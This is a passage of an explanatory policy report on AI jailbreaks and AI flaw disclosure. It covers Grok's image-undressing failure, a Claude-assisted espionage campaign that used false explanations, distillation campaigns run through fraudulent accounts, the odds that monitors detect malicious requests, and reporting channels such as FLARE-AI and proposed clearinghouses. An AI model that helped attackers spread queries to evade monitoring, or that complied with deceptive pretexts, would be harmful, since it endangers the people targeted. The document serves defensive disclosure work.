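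The training suggests that Boko Haram's members reused jailbreaks rather than finding their own, since one person who can find or copy a working jailbreak can teach it to the whole class. But interviews with former members are better evidence of what a group wants than of what it can do, and the reports don't establish whether the instructors devised anything new or how often the answers were useful.

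FAR.AI's test also makes it plausible that attackers reuse known methods. An attacker who can break Grok for $58 with mostly published techniques has no reason to pay for original research. Searching for a new method makes sense only if the published ones have stopped working and no weaker model will do. That is more likely to be true of a well-funded group that wants a particular capability than of an ordinary criminal.

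The evidence is probably biased towards reuse, though, because developers are more likely to recognise a jailbreak that resembles one they already know. Published and simple methods probably account for much of the known misuse, but this doesn't show that attackers rarely find new ones.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

xAI could have found the Grok failure before release with very little testing. If only one in ten requests to undress someone in a photograph had succeeded, a tester making 29 such requests would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The May reports had already supplied the kind of request to try. Bulk querying would have been unnecessary.

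Testers would have found it harder to predict how many people would make such requests. A test based on Grok's normal traffic in mid-December would have understated the problem, because the number of images rose 14-fold after Musk's post. Forecasts have this weakness when they assume future queries will resemble past ones. Grok's public replies made the problem worse, because anyone who saw a successful request could learn how to make another. xAI hadn't assessed Grok's account on X separately because it considered the account just another way to use existing abilities. The commissioner was right to object, because a model that answers in public also needs to be tested as a public service.

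Testing before release would have done less to stop the espionage. A tester could easily have shown that false explanations sometimes work on Claude, but not how to fix the problem. Security professionals ask for much the same help as hackers do, and a model that refused all of them would be useless for defence. The deception can be detected mainly from a customer's behaviour over many requests, which testers can't observe before release.

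Monitoring is much more likely to catch a long campaign like this one, against 30 organisations, than a single dangerous question. If a monitor has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of detecting each malicious request, someone who makes ten requests has a 1% chance of being detected, compared with 26% for 300 requests and 95% for 3,000. Even so, Anthropic caught this campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

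Grok's public account hardly needed monitoring, since journalists and researchers could see and count the images. xAI needed a rule for when to switch off the editing feature and someone with the authority to do it on 28 December. Turning off one feature for a few days would have been far less disruptive than the suspension of Fable 5.

Only xAI could have seen what people were making in the private versions of Grok, its app and website. When the Canadian regulator asked how many harmful deepfakes these had produced, xAI answered that it had no reliable way to tell.

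## Shared reporting and data exchange between developers

The May 2025 warning about Grok reached the public through a news site. People who find a failure in an AI model often have no better way to report it and no assurance that anyone will fix it. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Stanford HAI that these people either email the developer and never hear about the report again, or shame the company on social media.

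### Whom to tell

If the researcher who noticed the misread dates belongs to no bounty programme and the model is Google's, they can give the wrong answer a thumbs-down and pick a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a form for unlawful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both routes. The thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement, and the legal form carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither route let them explain how they had obtained the answer. This omission is serious for systematic failures, because the developer needs to know which kind of input goes wrong, and a single bad answer may not reveal that. SpaceXAI offers an email address, the same one from which Barton-Cooper received an automated reply about a chemical weapon.

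In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know these systems existed. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most identify the model only by name. Developers said they also need the version, the user's location and whether the person reached the model through a website, an app or another company's product.

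When several models share a failure, a responsible finder might want to report it to a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in all the forms could take a day or more. Many people will report the failure to only one developer.

This can leave the other developers' users exposed for weeks. In the refund example, the first developer received the report on 12 June and took 19 days to change its model. If a second developer hears on the same day and also needs 19 days, both models are fixed on 1 July. If the second developer hears only when the first announces its repair, the second model stays broken until 20 July, and any customer who reads the announcement knows what to try on it.

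Some failures can be published without first being reported privately to the developer. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the independent evaluator Transluce promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be widely seen as undesirable, be something attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and have a feasible fix. The date failure might qualify, but a habit of giving bad medical advice probably wouldn't, and publishing that habit early could warn the people it endangers.

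### The legal risk of looking

Even harmless testing may break a developer's rules. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these terms deters people from looking for flaws. Someone who uses a script to send a model 10,000 dates and see which ones it misreads could fall under either phrase, and the developer could ban their account or sue them.

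New laws may not help. The campaign group Disclose.io reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none would legally protect people who use AI in security research. One bill, Michigan's HB 4668, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". It would place no duty on researchers, but it would give developers more reason to block anything that looks like hacking, including requests from people who intend to report what they find.

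### A standard report, legal protection and a coordination centre

In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers copy three conventions from software security. The 34 authors include people from universities, bounty companies, Google and Microsoft.

A standard flaw report lists the system, the time, the policy that the behaviour violates and the steps to reproduce it. For failures in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel recommend adding how often the failure occurs for relevant prompts. Without that figure, a developer who tries the prompt a few times and sees nothing wrong may dismiss the report as mistaken.

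They also asked for a safe harbour, a developer's commitment not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke its testing rules. Stanford HAI's description also includes protection against punitive account bans. Such a promise would remove most of the risk of testing one company's model, but it wouldn't bind prosecutors or another developer whose model the researcher then tests for the same failure.

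The most ambitious part was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help with the fix, including the model's developer, companies that host the model, makers of apps built on it and government agencies. It would also set a delay before public disclosure, and a developer that needed longer would have to ask for an extension. In the refund example, both developers and both shops could have learned of the misread dates on the same day, and the shops could have checked late returns by hand until the developers fixed the models.

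### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

Software has had a body of this kind since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, receives reports of flaws and contacts the affected vendors. It helps them agree on fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single vendor can keep a flaw secret indefinitely under this system. Someone who finds a flaw also needs to deal with only one organisation, which has no product to defend.

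FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect AI failures to that machinery. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere released it on 1 July 2026, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. It is a free online form that starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material of children?

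The last question protects the finder, because merely possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many places. Someone who saved Grok's images of children as proof could have broken the law by attaching them to a report. FLARE-AI doesn't accept the material and directs these finders to the proper authorities.

The answers to the other two questions determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, with up to 30 available for more detail. FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the finder named. These can include the developers, CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and public databases of AI incidents. The finder chooses who gets the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone.

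Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's process. But at launch Zhu and colleagues, who built it, called it a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They didn't name the organisations, but CERT/CC is probably one, since staff from the CERT programme helped write the paper. For most other recipients, the finder still had to download the report and send it on.

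The launch announcement gives no count of reports. Longpre and colleagues held sessions in which security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and the participants' complaints led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. This is good evidence that the form became easier to fill in. Longpre and colleagues left for later work the questions of whether the form leads people to report more failures or developers to fix them sooner.

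CERT/CC's experience may also carry over less well than the comparison suggests. A coordinator can often find out which products include a flawed piece of shared software. Model failures don't depend on shared code, so somebody has to try the failing input on each model. FLARE-AI relies largely on the finder to say which models are affected. A coordinator that wanted to test them itself would need accounts with every developer, permission to test, and people who can judge the answers.

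### A clearinghouse that grades and pays

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept submissions year-round from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade each jailbreak by a published standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. After the embargo, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the developers.

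The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Nobody outside the companies can currently compare how quickly they respond. The clearinghouse could measure this because it would know when each report arrived and could check when the jailbreak stopped working. It still wouldn't know when attackers had found the same jailbreak.

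Funding the bounties with developers' money is a weakness, because a company that disliked its grades could stop contributing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't propose to compel anyone to join, and the developers that ignore reports now are the least likely to volunteer. Developers might still join to hear about jailbreaks found on rivals' models and to reduce the chance of learning about a failure from social media.

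Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave feedback on FLARE-AI, but this doesn't commit the companies to act on the reports. Google still prefers that people report jailbreaks through buttons in its products rather than through a disclosure programme. Anthropic has gone furthest, with an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Whether liability keeps developers silent

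Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect some of the silence is deliberate. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. By this argument, a company that answers a jailbreak report has shown it knew of the danger, and it will look worse in court if someone is hurt before it fixes the problem.

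The evidence that developers worry about liability is good. OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. But this doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report for legal reasons. OpenAI runs bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks, which create the kind of record that, according to this argument, OpenAI should fear.

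Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence. Even if nobody at xAI answered Barton-Cooper's email and screenshots, a plaintiff could use them to argue that the company was warned and did nothing. Ignoring the report avoids only the internal discussion of how serious it was. A staff shortage would explain an unanswered inbox just as well, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow for that too. A law protecting developers who promptly fix reported failures would help if they are right about the motive, and do little harm otherwise.

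### What developers share with each other

Some exchange between developers already takes place, out of public view. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

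| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Who is attacking, by what route, and technical traces of the attack |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own |

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing their own models or generating training examples that close a known gap.

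A jailbreak found on one company's model is useful to another company because safeguard classifiers that read requests and answers learn from text. The jailbreak's text is the same whichever model it was aimed at. The *Rapid Response* experiments showed that a classifier can learn to block most jailbreaks of one kind from a single example. A developer can therefore protect its model against a jailbreak before anyone tries it on that model. Developers may have to relabel shared examples, however, since they draw the line between harmful and harmless requests in different places. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity would also need new measurements, because every model's internals are different.

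How much a developer gains from sharing depends on whether the other developers see different attacks. Suppose each of six developers notices 20% of the new kinds of jailbreak that appear in a month. If they notice them independently, the six together notice about 74%, so sharing almost quadruples the number each can train on. If all six notice the same 20%, sharing adds nothing. The real gain is probably in between, since attackers reuse popular jailbreaks across models but each developer has its own customers, testers and bounties.

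Little public information exists about how members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws and whole repositories of jailbreaks, and that this had helped improve their models, but it gave no numbers. Longpre and colleagues, however, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts can be right, because the Forum's exchange is confidential and the researchers consulted their experts between June and August 2025, when the agreement was only a few months old. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel, which would settle the question without revealing any jailbreaks.

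SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, wasn't on the Forum's membership list in May 2026. FAR.AI's test found many jailbreaks that worked on both Gemini and Grok. If Google had shared them through the Forum, SpaceXAI would not have received them. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models.

### Sixteen million queries

The exchange between developers that outsiders know most about concerned the copying of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

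| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported about the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | It used hundreds of accounts of several types |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Anthropic detected it while it was still running |

These companies wanted Claude's abilities rather than its failures, but their campaigns show how many queries a determined outsider can send. MiniMax sent about 24 times the 540,000 requests that FAR.AI would have needed to try all its jailbreak combinations on all its harmful questions. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An attacker with the same setup could start searching a new model for failures on the day it came out, so the developer's head start would come entirely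 from testing before release.

The totals don't show how many queries got through before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic hasn't said when each campaign began or when it first became suspicious, and some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges came after the detection. The requests also looked harmless individually. Anthropic's example is an ordinary instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Repeated questions about nerve agents would set off safeguards much sooner. The figures are therefore a better guide for failures like the misread dates, whose test queries look like normal business, than for weapons jailbreaks.

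The campaigns also show that banning accounts is a weaker deterrent than it seems. The average account handled fewer than 700 exchanges. The companies bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. An independent researcher with one account has far more to lose from a ban. Anthropic responded partly by tightening checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited those routes most often. The tighter checks will also make it harder for honest researchers to get access.

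Other companies helped identify who was responsible. Anthropic matched network addresses and request details, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic then shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum.

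Pooling this information could also help against people searching for failures, because a search divided among five services may look small on each one. But developers probably find it easier to share evidence of copying than jailbreaks. All of them lose business to a company that copies their models, and the evidence describes someone else's misconduct, whereas a jailbreak report describes a weakness in the sender's own product. Cooperation against copying is therefore only weak evidence that rivals also share their worst jailbreaks promptly.

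### Government channels

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, many of which people now find with AI, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks or other failures of the models themselves.

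The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. It aims partly to reduce duplicated searching, which would help maintainers like those of Linux and Samba. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle checks AI-assisted reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws on through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems a fair expectation, since maintainers are already struggling to produce patches and would still have to write them after the flaws were sorted.

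Jailbreaks and software flaws reach the US government by different routes. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made separate commitments to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to join the software clearinghouse. People outside the company who find a jailbreak have no equivalent route. Gold Eagle could accept a software flaw found with a jailbroken model, but it has no reason under its remit to accept the jailbreak itself.

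Some laws require developers to report to governments, but mostly after something has gone badly wrong. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they discover an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, although it also includes a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it would not normally count. The Claude Code espionage campaign, which caused no known deaths or injuries, would probably not count either.

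The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and Article 73 sets separate rules for systems in high-risk uses such as medicine or hiring. A serious incident is again one that has led to harm, for example to someone's health, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. Regulators can learn from these reports that an attacker found a failure first. The reports do little to help defenders find failures before attackers do, but they make a second attack of the same kind less likely.

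The Frontier Model Forum argues that this division is right, and that voluntary sharing is the better channel for near misses and early warnings. It warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. The warning is plausible, since a company's lawyers would want to review every message, though the Forum's members also have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties. However, a voluntary system depends on the goodwill of the companies with the most to hide. A developer that ignores a report of a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons may not have broken any reporting rule.

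### Leaks, competition law and a store worth stealing

Every extra recipient of a report is another chance for it to leak. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the fix, telling one developer carries a 2% risk and telling a dozen organisations carries a 22% risk. Extra recipients also lengthen the embargo, which has to last until the slowest developer has finished its repair. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, the slowest of five developers will need about 23 days on average.

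Sharing the details is worth those drawbacks when the failure exists in several models and an attacker could easily find it, but not when it affects only one model, so it makes sense to test the other models first. A coordinator could also send most recipients a general description and give the full prompts only to developers whose models fail. The Dirty Frag embargo collapsed on the day it began because someone outside it had read the public fix, so even a group that leaks nothing can't count on having the full time it agreed on.

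Competition law is a more manageable problem. Regulators are wary when rivals meet in private, because they may exchange business plans or agree on how to treat customers. Partly for this reason, the Forum keeps its list of topics and permitted uses narrow, and it describes its exchange as compliant with antitrust rules. A 2015 US law has also given companies explicit antitrust and liability protection when they share information about cyber threats. According to Wiley Rein, that law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, it might not cover information about a jailbreak that extracts advice on biological weapons, which isn't a cyber threat in the usual sense.

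Sharing reports and data could make the largest developers safer while smaller ones fall behind. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that automated reports favour organisations with the staff to process them. Since attackers can switch to the least protected model that can do what they need, the public gains less from an exchange that leaves out that model's developer.

As with 0DIN's unpublished reports, the greatest danger is that someone steals a central store of working jailbreaks. A jailbreak is usually easier to use than the software exploits the Shadow Brokers leaked. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports on a central server. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want couldn't do the same, because it would have to keep each jailbreak long enough to grade it, follow the repair and pay the finder.

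The number of working jailbreaks a thief could steal from a shared database would depend mainly on how quickly developers fix them. If ten new jailbreaks were added each week and repairs took four weeks on average, about 40 would still work at any time. If repairs took one week, about ten would. Deleting the full prompts after a repair would stop old entries from helping someone devise new attacks. For open-weight models, the details remain dangerous for as long as anyone uses an old copy.

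Gold Eagle may hold data that is more tempting to attackers, because it collects reports of software flaws from many companies, and many of those flaws will not have a patch yet. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).
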